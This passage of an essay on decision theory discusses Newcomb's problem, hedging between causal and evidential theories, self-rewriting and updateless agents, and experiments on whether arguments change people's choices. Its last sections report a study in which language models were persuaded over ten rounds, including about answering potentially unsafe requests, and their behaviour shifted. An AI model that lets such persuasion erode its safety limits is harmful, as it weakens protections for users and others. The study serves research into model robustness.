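All this assumes that a dollar at stake under EDT counts for as much as a dollar at stake under CDT. Such comparisons are a serious problem in ethics, where it is unclear how to weigh the wrongness of breaking a promise on one moral theory against the loss of welfare on another. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is easier in decision theory. Both EDT and CDT use the values Ada already has and differ only in which probabilities they multiply those values by, so the same scale should work for both.

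One objection is that a common scale unfairly favours EDT, since EDT will nearly always have the larger stakes. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case where CDT's stakes are larger. A donor can take a box with $10,000 for a good charity, and a second box may hold $20,000. The donor's evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses the same way, and gives to a cause that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. CDT's stakes are $10,000. EDT's would be $9,600 without the twin, but the twin's matching choice halves them to $4,800. The case shows that a common scale doesn't favour EDT by definition, though MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare.

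If Ada rejected the common scale and gave each theory's preference equal weight before multiplying by her credences, the size of the prize would no longer matter, and she would follow the theory she thought more likely. A rival principle, My Favourite Theory, leads to the same choice without comparing stakes. On either view, her friend again needs a ratio of more than 9,999.

Hedging also leads to a regress. If Ada should allow for her doubts about CDT, she should presumably allow for her doubts about hedging, and then for her doubts about how to allow for those. It is also unclear what kind of "should" this is. In ethics one can say that a person morally ought to do one thing but, given her uncertainty, rationally ought to do another. CDT and EDT are already theories of what she rationally ought to do, so that distinction is hard to use here. MacAskill and colleagues leave both problems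 unsolved and call it an open question whether one ought to hedge.

### A causal argument for one box

An argument might instead start from CDT and lead to one-boxing. Wolfgang Spohn, whose betting argument helped launch the view that deliberation crowds out prediction, was by his own account an ardent two-boxer from 1976. Two-boxers usually explain why they end up with less money by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Spohn came to think this answer sounded self-pitying, and in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

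His argument concerns the diagram of causes and effects that a follower of CDT uses:

1. The ordinary diagram shows Ada's act and the prediction as separate causes of how much money she gets. No arrow connects the two, so both boxes come out ahead.
2. Something must explain why the predictions are so accurate. The act doesn't cause the prediction and the prediction doesn't cause the act, so they must have a common cause.
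3. Ada's act results from her decision, the state of mind in which her beliefs and desires settle on an intention. The ordinary diagram leaves this out. Spohn adds it, and calls the result a reflexive model.
4. Suppose the decision is itself the common cause, because the predictor can detect it. Deciding on one box then causes Ada to take one box *and* causes the predictor to fill it.
5. Judged by its effects, that decision is worth $990,000, and deciding on both boxes is worth $11,000.

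These are EDT's figures, but they now come from arrows that run forward in time. If we remove the decision from the diagram again, an arrow runs from the act back to the prediction. Spohn explains this arrow as the trace of a common cause, not as backward causation.

He doesn't accept EDT's advice in general. If a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, he thinks a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some separate route, it would be better not to have the desire, and a rational person would neither have it nor smoke.

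Ellery Eells had drawn a similar diagram for his argument that an agent who knows her own mind should take both boxes. In his version, some further factor influences both the prediction and Ada's decision. Spohn and Eells disagree about what the predictor detects. Spohn's conclusion follows if the predictor detects the decision itself, and Eells's follows if the predictor detects something that influences the decision.

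The argument is most convincing for a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness, and a brain scanner checks the intention. By noon the money is won or lost, so there seems to be no reason to drink, and anyone who foresees this can't form the intention. Spohn answers that a person can decide before midnight to drink the toxin, and that deciding includes refusing to reconsider. Someone who decides this way gets both the money and the sickness, and the money is worth more to them than avoiding the sickness.

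In Newcomb's problem, however, Ada may hear about the boxes only when she is standing in front of them. A decision she makes then can't have caused an earlier prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been "committed to one-box all along", and that she discovers this by deliberating. He points out that people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that an unconsidered commitment sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

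It is especially weak for Ada. She is 99.99% sure that she has been committed to taking *both* boxes, and if so, the predictor has seen that commitment and left the box empty. If Spohn's paper changes her mind this morning, her new decision comes too late to fill it, and his own model then favours taking both. She can gain from the paper only if she reads it before the predictor examines her. His model also gives the agent a credence of exactly 1 about her own state of mind when she decides, so it does not allow Ada to learn from an argument that she had misread herself.

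### An agent that can rewrite itself

Timing matters in the same way for an agent that can change its own program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading program that follows CDT and a researcher who can perfectly predict its actions from its code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a program that follows CDT pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

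Now suppose the program can rewrite itself before the researcher reads its code. Rewriting itself to refuse payment would cause the researcher to keep the virus to himself, which would save the program $100 million. CDT ranks acts by their effects, so it recommends this rewrite. The program therefore gives up following CDT in such cases without anyone having to persuade it that CDT is false.

The new rule has an odd gap. Suppose Ada can rewrite her own decision procedure at 7 a.m. One predictor examined her at 6 and then prepared a pair of boxes, and another will do the same at 8.

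| When the predictor examines Ada | What CDT expects from a rewrite to one-boxing | Rule Ada adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | Loses $1,000, since the contents are already fixed | Take both boxes |
| 8 a.m. | Gains $979,000, since it causes a better prediction | Take one box |

She therefore adopts a rule under which only predictions made after the rewrite affect her choice. CDT counts only what the rewrite would cause, and nothing she does at 7 can cause a prediction made at 6. It therefore gives her no reason to become a one-boxer in every case, even though one-boxers also do well with predictors who looked early. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma. If someone can change one program after it has been copied but before it acts, CDT recommends changing it to defect.

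Ada will not close the gap later either. If she reviews her rule at 9 a.m., she will again ask what a change would cause and find that it would cost her $1,000 with the first predictor. She may know that one-boxers leave that predictor's room with a million dollars, but she thinks they were just luckier in how they were made. Her starting belief about what her choices can affect keeps her from repairing herself further, and no observation contradicts it. Only an argument about what should count as a consequence of her choice could help, and her present rule gives her no reason to look for one.

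Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies when an agent's design survives even though the agent is free to modify it, a property known as tiling. Any feature that guarantees this survival must itself survive each modification, or the guarantee fails. CDT doesn't tile in a world with predictors, because an agent that follows CDT would replace it. The replacement may well tile despite its gap, so an agent's approval of its own rule is poor evidence that the rule is good.

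### Policies chosen in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the gap by having the agent choose a policy, which specifies an act for every observation it might make, instead of deciding what is best now. The agent picks the policy that was best according to its original prior and sticks to it whatever it later learns.

Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she pays it $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. The agent sees the coin land tails and pays. Its belief that the coin landed tails has gone from 50% to certainty without changing what it does, whereas with hedging, Ada's behaviour changed though her belief barely did.

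An updateless agent can still respond to evidence and argument. Its policy may be to carry an umbrella when the forecast is bad, or to take the right-hand path when it hears a good argument for doing so. But it evaluates the policy using its prior, and it can't use new information to overrule that evaluation. Whether learning changes its behavior therefore depends on what the prior contains.

In an example from Demski, an agent is unsure whether value lies in puppies or in rainbows. It gives each hypothesis a probability of 50% and will later learn which is true. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies do. If each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true, the best policy is to wait for the answer and then make whichever one matters, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90, or 95. Making rainbows regardless is worth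 only 50.

But suppose that, under each hypothesis, what happens in the other possible world also counts in full. If rainbows matter, rainbows made in the puppy world count too. Making rainbows in both worlds is now worth 0.5 × 200, or 100, while finding out is still worth 95. So the agent makes rainbows even after learning for certain that puppies are what matters. A stranger possibility can have the same effect. Suppose the prior gives one chance in 10,000 to a world where lizards pay a fortune to agents that would refuse the coin deal. If the fortune is more than about $49.5 million, the agent will refuse the deal everywhere, even after seeing proof that there are no lizards.

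Demski's amendment, open-minded updatelessness, lets the prior improve. In one version, the agent follows the policy that would have been best according to its beliefs at some earlier time, and that earlier time gradually moves forward. The agent might still pay when a coin lands tails today, because paying was the best policy according to its beliefs last month. If the predictor came back every week and asked for another $100 over the same toss, the agent would pay for a while and eventually stop, whereas plain UDT would pay for ever.

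The reason for the amendment is that an agent may be unsure which prior it should have. Honouring a bet on a coin that really was fair is different from honouring a bet the agent made only because its first guess about the world was foolish. Demski also sketches a way to decide how long to keep paying, which treats the heads and tails branches as two parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 in either branch, the predictor will ask five times, and the parties maximise the product of their final sums. Paying twice gives $300 × $20,500, slightly more than the $200 × $30,500 from paying three times, so the agent pays twice and then refuses.

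Each time an open-minded agent abandons an old prior, it gives up gains it expected under that prior. One critic replied that an agent can be updateless about some decisions and learn from others, but can't do both with the same decision. Demski accepts the trade-off and doesn't insist that every agent must eventually abandon its old prior.

### Did the agent leave its procedure?

In several of these cases, an agent that had been following CDT ends up taking one box or refusing to pay a blackmailer. Whether its decision procedure has changed depends on what counts as part of the procedure. On a narrow reading, the procedure is the rule the agent applies to payoffs, such as ranking acts by their effects. On a wide reading, it also includes how the agent responds to arguments, when it hedges, and what it would rewrite itself to be. An agent moved by an argument may therefore have changed its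 procedure in the narrow sense, while in the wide sense it kept the same procedure and only discovered what that procedure was.

The hedging argument works with a small shift in credence only if Ada was already disposed to hedge, so it depends on the wide reading. In that case her procedure stays the same, and her friend has changed only one of its inputs. But then she was wrong to think that she ranked acts purely by their effects. If she did, a 0.18% credence in EDT would not change her choice. Her friend would first have to turn her into a hedger, which would be a change of procedure on the narrow reading.

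Spohn needs only the narrow reading, on which Ada's rule has not changed. She still chooses by effects, but her diagram now includes effects of her decision that she had overlooked. The case resembles the $5,000 charge for touching the transparent box, where the same rule received a different input. If, as Spohn suggests, she was committed to taking one box all along, then her prediction of her own choice was badly wrong, even though her belief about her rule was right.

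Ada, the self-rewriting agent, changes decision theories only on the narrow reading. Before 7 a.m. she ranks acts by their effects, and afterwards she sometimes doesn't. On the wide reading, rewriting herself was what an agent like her does when given the chance, and a predictor with a copy of her original program could have foreseen it.

UDT builds in the wide reading, because the original policy already lists a response to every argument the agent might hear. An argument can change what the agent does next, but it can't make the agent abandon its policy. The open-minded version does change in the narrow sense, because it switches from one prior to another, but not in the wide sense, because its procedure always included the schedule for switching.

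On the wide reading, Ada can't leave her procedure, but her confidence is also much harder to justify. To be 99.99% sure that she is a two-boxer in the wide sense, she must be almost sure that no argument she might hear would ever make her stop two-boxing. Her past choices are weak evidence of that, because she made them before she had heard most of those arguments.

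## Do people and language models change how they decide when given an argument?

Researchers have almost never taken someone who was nearly certain how she decides, argued that she was wrong, and recorded both how sure she was afterward and what she chose next. In the closest experiments, researchers give people arguments for a rule of rational choice and let them revise choices that break it. They record changes in people's choices, and sometimes in their support for the rule, but not how sure people were about how they decide.

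### Savage changes his mind

The best-known case involves one person. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage some imaginary choices between lotteries. A standard version uses 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer lottery | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
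| First choice, riskier lottery | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer lottery | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier lottery | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safer lottery in the first choice, where it guarantees a million dollars, and the riskier one in the second. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same in both lotteries. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, such tickets should not affect the decision, so a person should take the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times.

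Savage's choices broke this principle, even though he had built it into his own theory of rational choice. After thinking it over, he changed his choices to fit the principle and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were not an error, because a careful person may reasonably pay extra for certainty.

An argument therefore changed what Savage chose but not his view of how one ought to choose. He could instead have kept his choices and given up the principle. Later experiments tried to find out whether other people would change their choices or give up the principle.

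### Arguments on both sides

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) gave business people problems of this kind, framed as financial decisions. After they had chosen, he showed them two written answers that supposedly came from other participants. One defended the choices that obey the principle, and the other defended Allais's choices by appealing to the value of certainty. The participants wrote down which answer they preferred and why, and MacCrimmon then interviewed them. They moved towards obeying the principle during the interviews, but he did not report how many ended up with choices that matched their reasons.

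Interviewers may persuade people when they mean only to check their understanding. Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 participants made hypothetical choices, read an argument for choosing differently, and chose again. In the second round, 17 made Allais's choices.

Slovic and Tversky then had a new group rate the arguments before making any choices. This group tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but a few minutes later their choices mostly obeyed Savage's principle. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile this result with their first experiment and drew no overall conclusion.

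Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments. Each participant read an argument against the pattern of choices she had just made.

| | Obeyed the principle at first | Broke it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 87 | 60 |
| Argument they read | For Allais's choices | For the principle |
| Number who then did as it recommended | 31 (36%) | 32 (53%) |

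Two more people in the first group also began to break the principle, though not in the way Allais had defended. The total number who broke it rose only from 60 to 61, but this understates the arguments' effect, because 65 of the 147 people switched between following the principle and breaking it.

If Savage was right, 53% of people followed a good argument and 36% followed a bad one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. An argument of this strength is no better evidence than one from a clever friend who had decided in advance to shake Ada's confidence. She would need 23 such arguments, all independent, to go from 99.99% to even odds. The calculation is rough, because the two groups had initially made different choices and may not have been equally easy to persuade. But it suggests that people change their choices far more readily than the evidence justifies, at least when they had no firm view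 beforehand.

A related experiment makes it less likely that participants switched just to please the experimenter. Some participants in that experiment read both arguments, so they could not tell which answer the experimenter wanted, and they switched about as often as those who read only one.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people commit themselves to a rule before they had any chance to break it. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

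1. For each of six standard rules, they decided whether the rule should make a choice for them or whether they would make it themselves. Pictures with coloured circles explained the rules.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the experimenters had picked because people tend to break the rules in such cases.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and a choice they had made. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

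Any of these decisions could determine how much a participant earned. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. One opposite rule told people who preferred A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10%.

People who had selected a rule broke it in 30% of the tests, compared with 24% for people who had declined it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So wanting to follow a rule was no sign that a person followed it. The same may be true of decision theorists, in which case Ada's sincere support for CDT would be very weak evidence that her own procedure ranks acts by their effects.

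The third stage is the closest to what Ada's friend does when he brings up her voting. There were 468 conflicts with the standard rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same options come up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
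| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Ignore a change to a part that both lotteries share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chances of high prizes | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 47% | 13% | 37% |

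When participants did settle a conflict, they usually did what Savage had done and changed the choice to fit the rule. In a few cases, they made some other change. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

Ada's friend cites her voting as evidence against her belief that she ranks acts by their effects. If she reacts like most of the participants who settled a conflict, she will keep that belief and stop voting. His argument would then have made the belief more accurate.

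People who left a conflict unresolved had not necessarily thought about it. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost a dollar, participants faced more conflicts. They left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last ones, which looks like fatigue.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people that tested only the independence rule, the counterpart of Savage's principle for lotteries with known probabilities. In 31% of cases, people who had selected the rule and broken it changed their choices to follow it. People who had selected the opposite rule changed their choices to follow that rule just as often. So at least some of these revisions may come from a general willingness to follow rules, whatever they prescribe.

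Participants who did poorly on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence rule (36% against 17%). Those who did well were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). People who changed their choices took 28 seconds on average to react, while those who dropped the rule took 41. One participant said the choices that conflicted with the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". If someone was already undecided, a rule can determine their choice without overturning a firm belief.

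### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all the rules alike. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time and corrected for some people and some rules supplying many more conflicts than others. They found that people reliably revised their choices to fit a rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. People did not reliably do so for independence, the rule closest to the one Savage and Allais had argued about. On that rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck's results therefore don't contradict those of Slovic and Tversky.

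Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the irrelevant-alternatives rule. On average, those who had selected the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, while those who had selected its opposite and broken that corrected 7%. The effect was real but much smaller than in Ohio, where the same measure gives 71% and 17%.

They suggest that people correct a violation only if they can see it. Transitivity is easy to check, whereas the independence rule requires a person to work out how two lotteries look after each has been mixed with a third. Someone might leave her choices unchanged because she doesn't understand why they break a rule, or because she understands and doesn't care, and it is hard to tell which from the data. The consistency rule doesn't fit this explanation, since it is the simplest of the six and showed no reliable effect, but so few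 people had selected its opposite that the comparison means little.

Another difference is whether participants can see any reason to break the rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the standard rules look too good. Next to an absurd opposite, almost any rule seems sensible, and nothing on the screen suggested why someone might want to depart from it. They dropped the opposites and chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as this pair:

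| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance. The dominance rule therefore favours Lottery 1. But someone who takes Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing when Lottery 2 would have paid €30, which a person who hates regret may want to avoid. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries at smaller stakes, 42% of participants chose Lottery 2.

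Herweg and colleagues tested four rules on 237 people in Bonn. At the end, the participants reviewed all their choices, including those that had broken no rule. Only 61% of their initial decisions about the rules were in favour, compared with 85% in Ohio. As in Ohio, people who supported a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't (41% and 39%).

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up supporting the rule and correcting her choices, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the cases fitted one of these descriptions, and 70% of those were intentional. In most of the other cases, the person had never broken the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck could not have found many intentional violations of this kind, because they offered a revision only to people who had first selected the rule, which excluded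 anyone who never wanted the rule and never followed it. But Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules, so the 70% would probably be lower for lotteries in general.

The Osnabrück results also suggest that people are easier to argue out of a choice when they can't think of a good reason for it. Before reading the arguments, about as many people broke Savage's principle by making the reverse of Allais's choices (riskier lottery first, then safer) as by making his. Hardly anyone defends the reverse pattern, and afterwards only 11 of the 147 people still showed it, while 50 made Allais's choices. Ada has an excellent reason for taking both boxes, the extra $1,000, so the participants most like her are probably those who kept their choices.

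These experiments are only partly comparable to Ada's case. They are all about risk, on which CDT and EDT need not disagree. Their participants also learned that their choices conflicted with a rule they *wanted* to follow, while Ada's belief is about the rule she *does* follow. The two are different because a person can want to follow a rule and know that they usually don't.

### Ethics classes and lunch receipts

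In these experiments, people revised a choice within an hour or two of making it, with a few dollars or euros at stake. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) looked for effects outside the laboratory in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control group, the ethics of giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

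The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the control group.

A second study by the same three philosophers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), got similar results. 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference to this. Receipts were available for only 113 of the students. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of these students' larger purchases, but did not fall among students who had not taken part.

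Arguments can therefore change what people do when nobody seems to be watching, though most meat purchases continued. In both studies, the share of students who held the new opinion rose by about twice as many percentage points as the share of meals with meat fell. Some of the persuaded students may already have been eating little meat, and other students may have bought less without changing their opinion, so we can't conclude that half of those persuaded failed to act. The effect of the arguments alone is also unclear, because the students had discussed them in a group and many had watched a video.

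The classes also gave the students no reason to doubt their view of how they make decisions. Someone who chooses food by weighing pleasure against harm can learn that the harm is greater than she thought and order something else. Like the $5,000 charge for touching the transparent box, the argument changes an input to her decision procedure and leaves the procedure the same.

### Forecasts of one's own conduct

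Ada's 99.99% is also a claim about how well she can predict herself. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, compared people's predictions about their own behavior with what they later did. Before a charity daffodil sale at Cornell University, 83% of the students they asked said they would buy at least one flower, and the students expected 56% of their peers to do so. In the end, 43% bought one.

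The students overestimated other people's generosity by 13 percentage points and their own by 40. They seem to have based their forecasts for themselves on their good intentions and their forecasts for others on how people usually behave. To better forecast her own choice, Ada might start with how often people like her take both boxes, then adjust for what she knows about herself.

People are probably better at predicting their own choices than the daffodil sale suggests. It is flattering to predict that you will buy a flower for charity, and easy to forget to do it, whereas Ada will have the money in front of her and has no particular wish to see herself as a two-boxer. Still, a credence of 0.9999 allows for only one error in 10,000 such forecasts. To justify it, she would need either a very long record of choices like this one or an unusually good understanding of why she makes them.

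### Philosophers and Newcomb's problem

The PhilPapers surveys give a rough indication of whether decades of argument about Newcomb's problem have changed the views of the people who know the arguments best. In the first survey, in 2009, 31% of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, and 21% towards taking one. Nearly half gave another answer, and many of them said they didn't know the problem well enough. By 2020, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among those who took a side, the share of two-boxers fell from about 60% to 56%.

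The 2020 survey covered a wider group of philosophers, so the small shift may not reflect anyone's change of mind. Many people can also change their minds while the totals stay steady, as happened in Osnabrück. Wolfgang Spohn switched from favoring two boxes to favoring one between the 1970s and 2012. However, the surveys ask only which choice is right, and nobody has tested what the respondents would actually do. Spohn's case shows that an argument can reverse a committed theorist's opinion about Newcomb's problem, but not what he would have done, before or after, if he had faced the actual boxes.

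### Language models under persuasion

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make it much easier to compare opinions with behaviour. A researcher can question the same model before and after a conversation, and watch what it does when given tools. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did both in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*.

The researchers first asked each model for its position on a question. They also gave it a task in which choosing one tool or action over another would imply a position. For example, a model that favoured veganism might be expected to pick a vegan restaurant. The model then held a conversation or read some texts, and the researchers repeated both measurements. A second model judged which position each action implied.

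In the persuasion test, another model spent ten rounds trying to change the first one's mind about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. In the reading test, the model read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The figures show how often a model's position changed. Both persuasion columns are for persuasion by means of facts and evidence:

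| Model | Stated belief, persuasion | Behaviour, persuasion | Stated belief, reading | Behaviour, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2% | 37.8% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 19.4% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Under persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated position much more often than its behaviour, but Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often than its stated position. The same pattern appeared when two models debated a topic from opposite sides. GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time and its behaviour 40.6% of the time, while Claude changed its stated position 24.9% of the time and its behaviour 40.0% of the time. So stated positions don't always change more easily than behaviour. Someone who only asked Claude for its opinion would underestimate how much the conversation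 had changed its behaviour.

For GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, most of the shift in stated belief came in the first few rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept shifting further as the conversation went on. Researchers who stopped after two rounds might have concluded that arguments affect only what models say they believe.

A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so some of these changes may be due to chance. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions after researching political topics on the web. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a figure of 72.7%, although the two tests used different questions.

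The positions that changed were probably not near-certain. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which models disagreed, and asked the models to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Persuasion with facts and evidence moved GPT-5 an average of 29 points away from its original side. A model that started at 95 would have had to move more than 45 points to change sides, so many of the reversals probably began closer to the middle.

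These beliefs were about abortion law or moral dilemmas, not about how the model itself makes decisions. The conversation also did not change the model's trained parameters, so a new conversation with the same settings and no memory of the exchange would start from the original default. The model's decision procedure stayed the same throughout on the wide reading of the term, which includes how an agent responds to arguments.

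### What models know about themselves

Testing a near-certain self-belief in a language model first requires knowing whether the model has any insight into its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model usually did better, which suggests that it was using information about itself that its past answers didn't contain. When the researchers altered the first model's behaviour by further training, its predictions changed to match.

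The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and the models of 2024 are now several generations old. But one could adapt the design to Ada's problem by asking a model how sure it is that it would take both boxes, giving it an argument, asking again, and then offering it the boxes.

*A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) provides part of what is needed to test whether arguments change how models decide. Some of its questions have uncontroversial answers and test whether a model understands the problem. Others ask for the model's view where decision theorists disagree. The models differed a good deal in their views, and those that understood the problems better tended to lean more towards EDT. This compares different models, so it does not show that a better argument would move any one of them towards one-boxing.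 A model's answer to a question about Newcomb's problem also does not establish what it would do as an agent with something to gain.

Developers don't always want a model to act on an argument it finds convincing. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic lists a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic tells Claude to keep to them even when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one, including one it thought of itself. Claude may grant that the argument is interesting and plausible and still decline. This resembles Scott Alexander's policy of not acting on arguments merely because one can't fault them, but it covers only a short list of acts.

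A model that followed this instruction perfectly could change its mind about an argument without changing what it did. But the constitution describes what Anthropic is aiming for, and whether training achieves it has to be tested. The persuasion tests by Geng and colleagues can't show whether it does, because Claude 4 Sonnet came out before the constitution and the tests used disputed questions instead of fixed limits.
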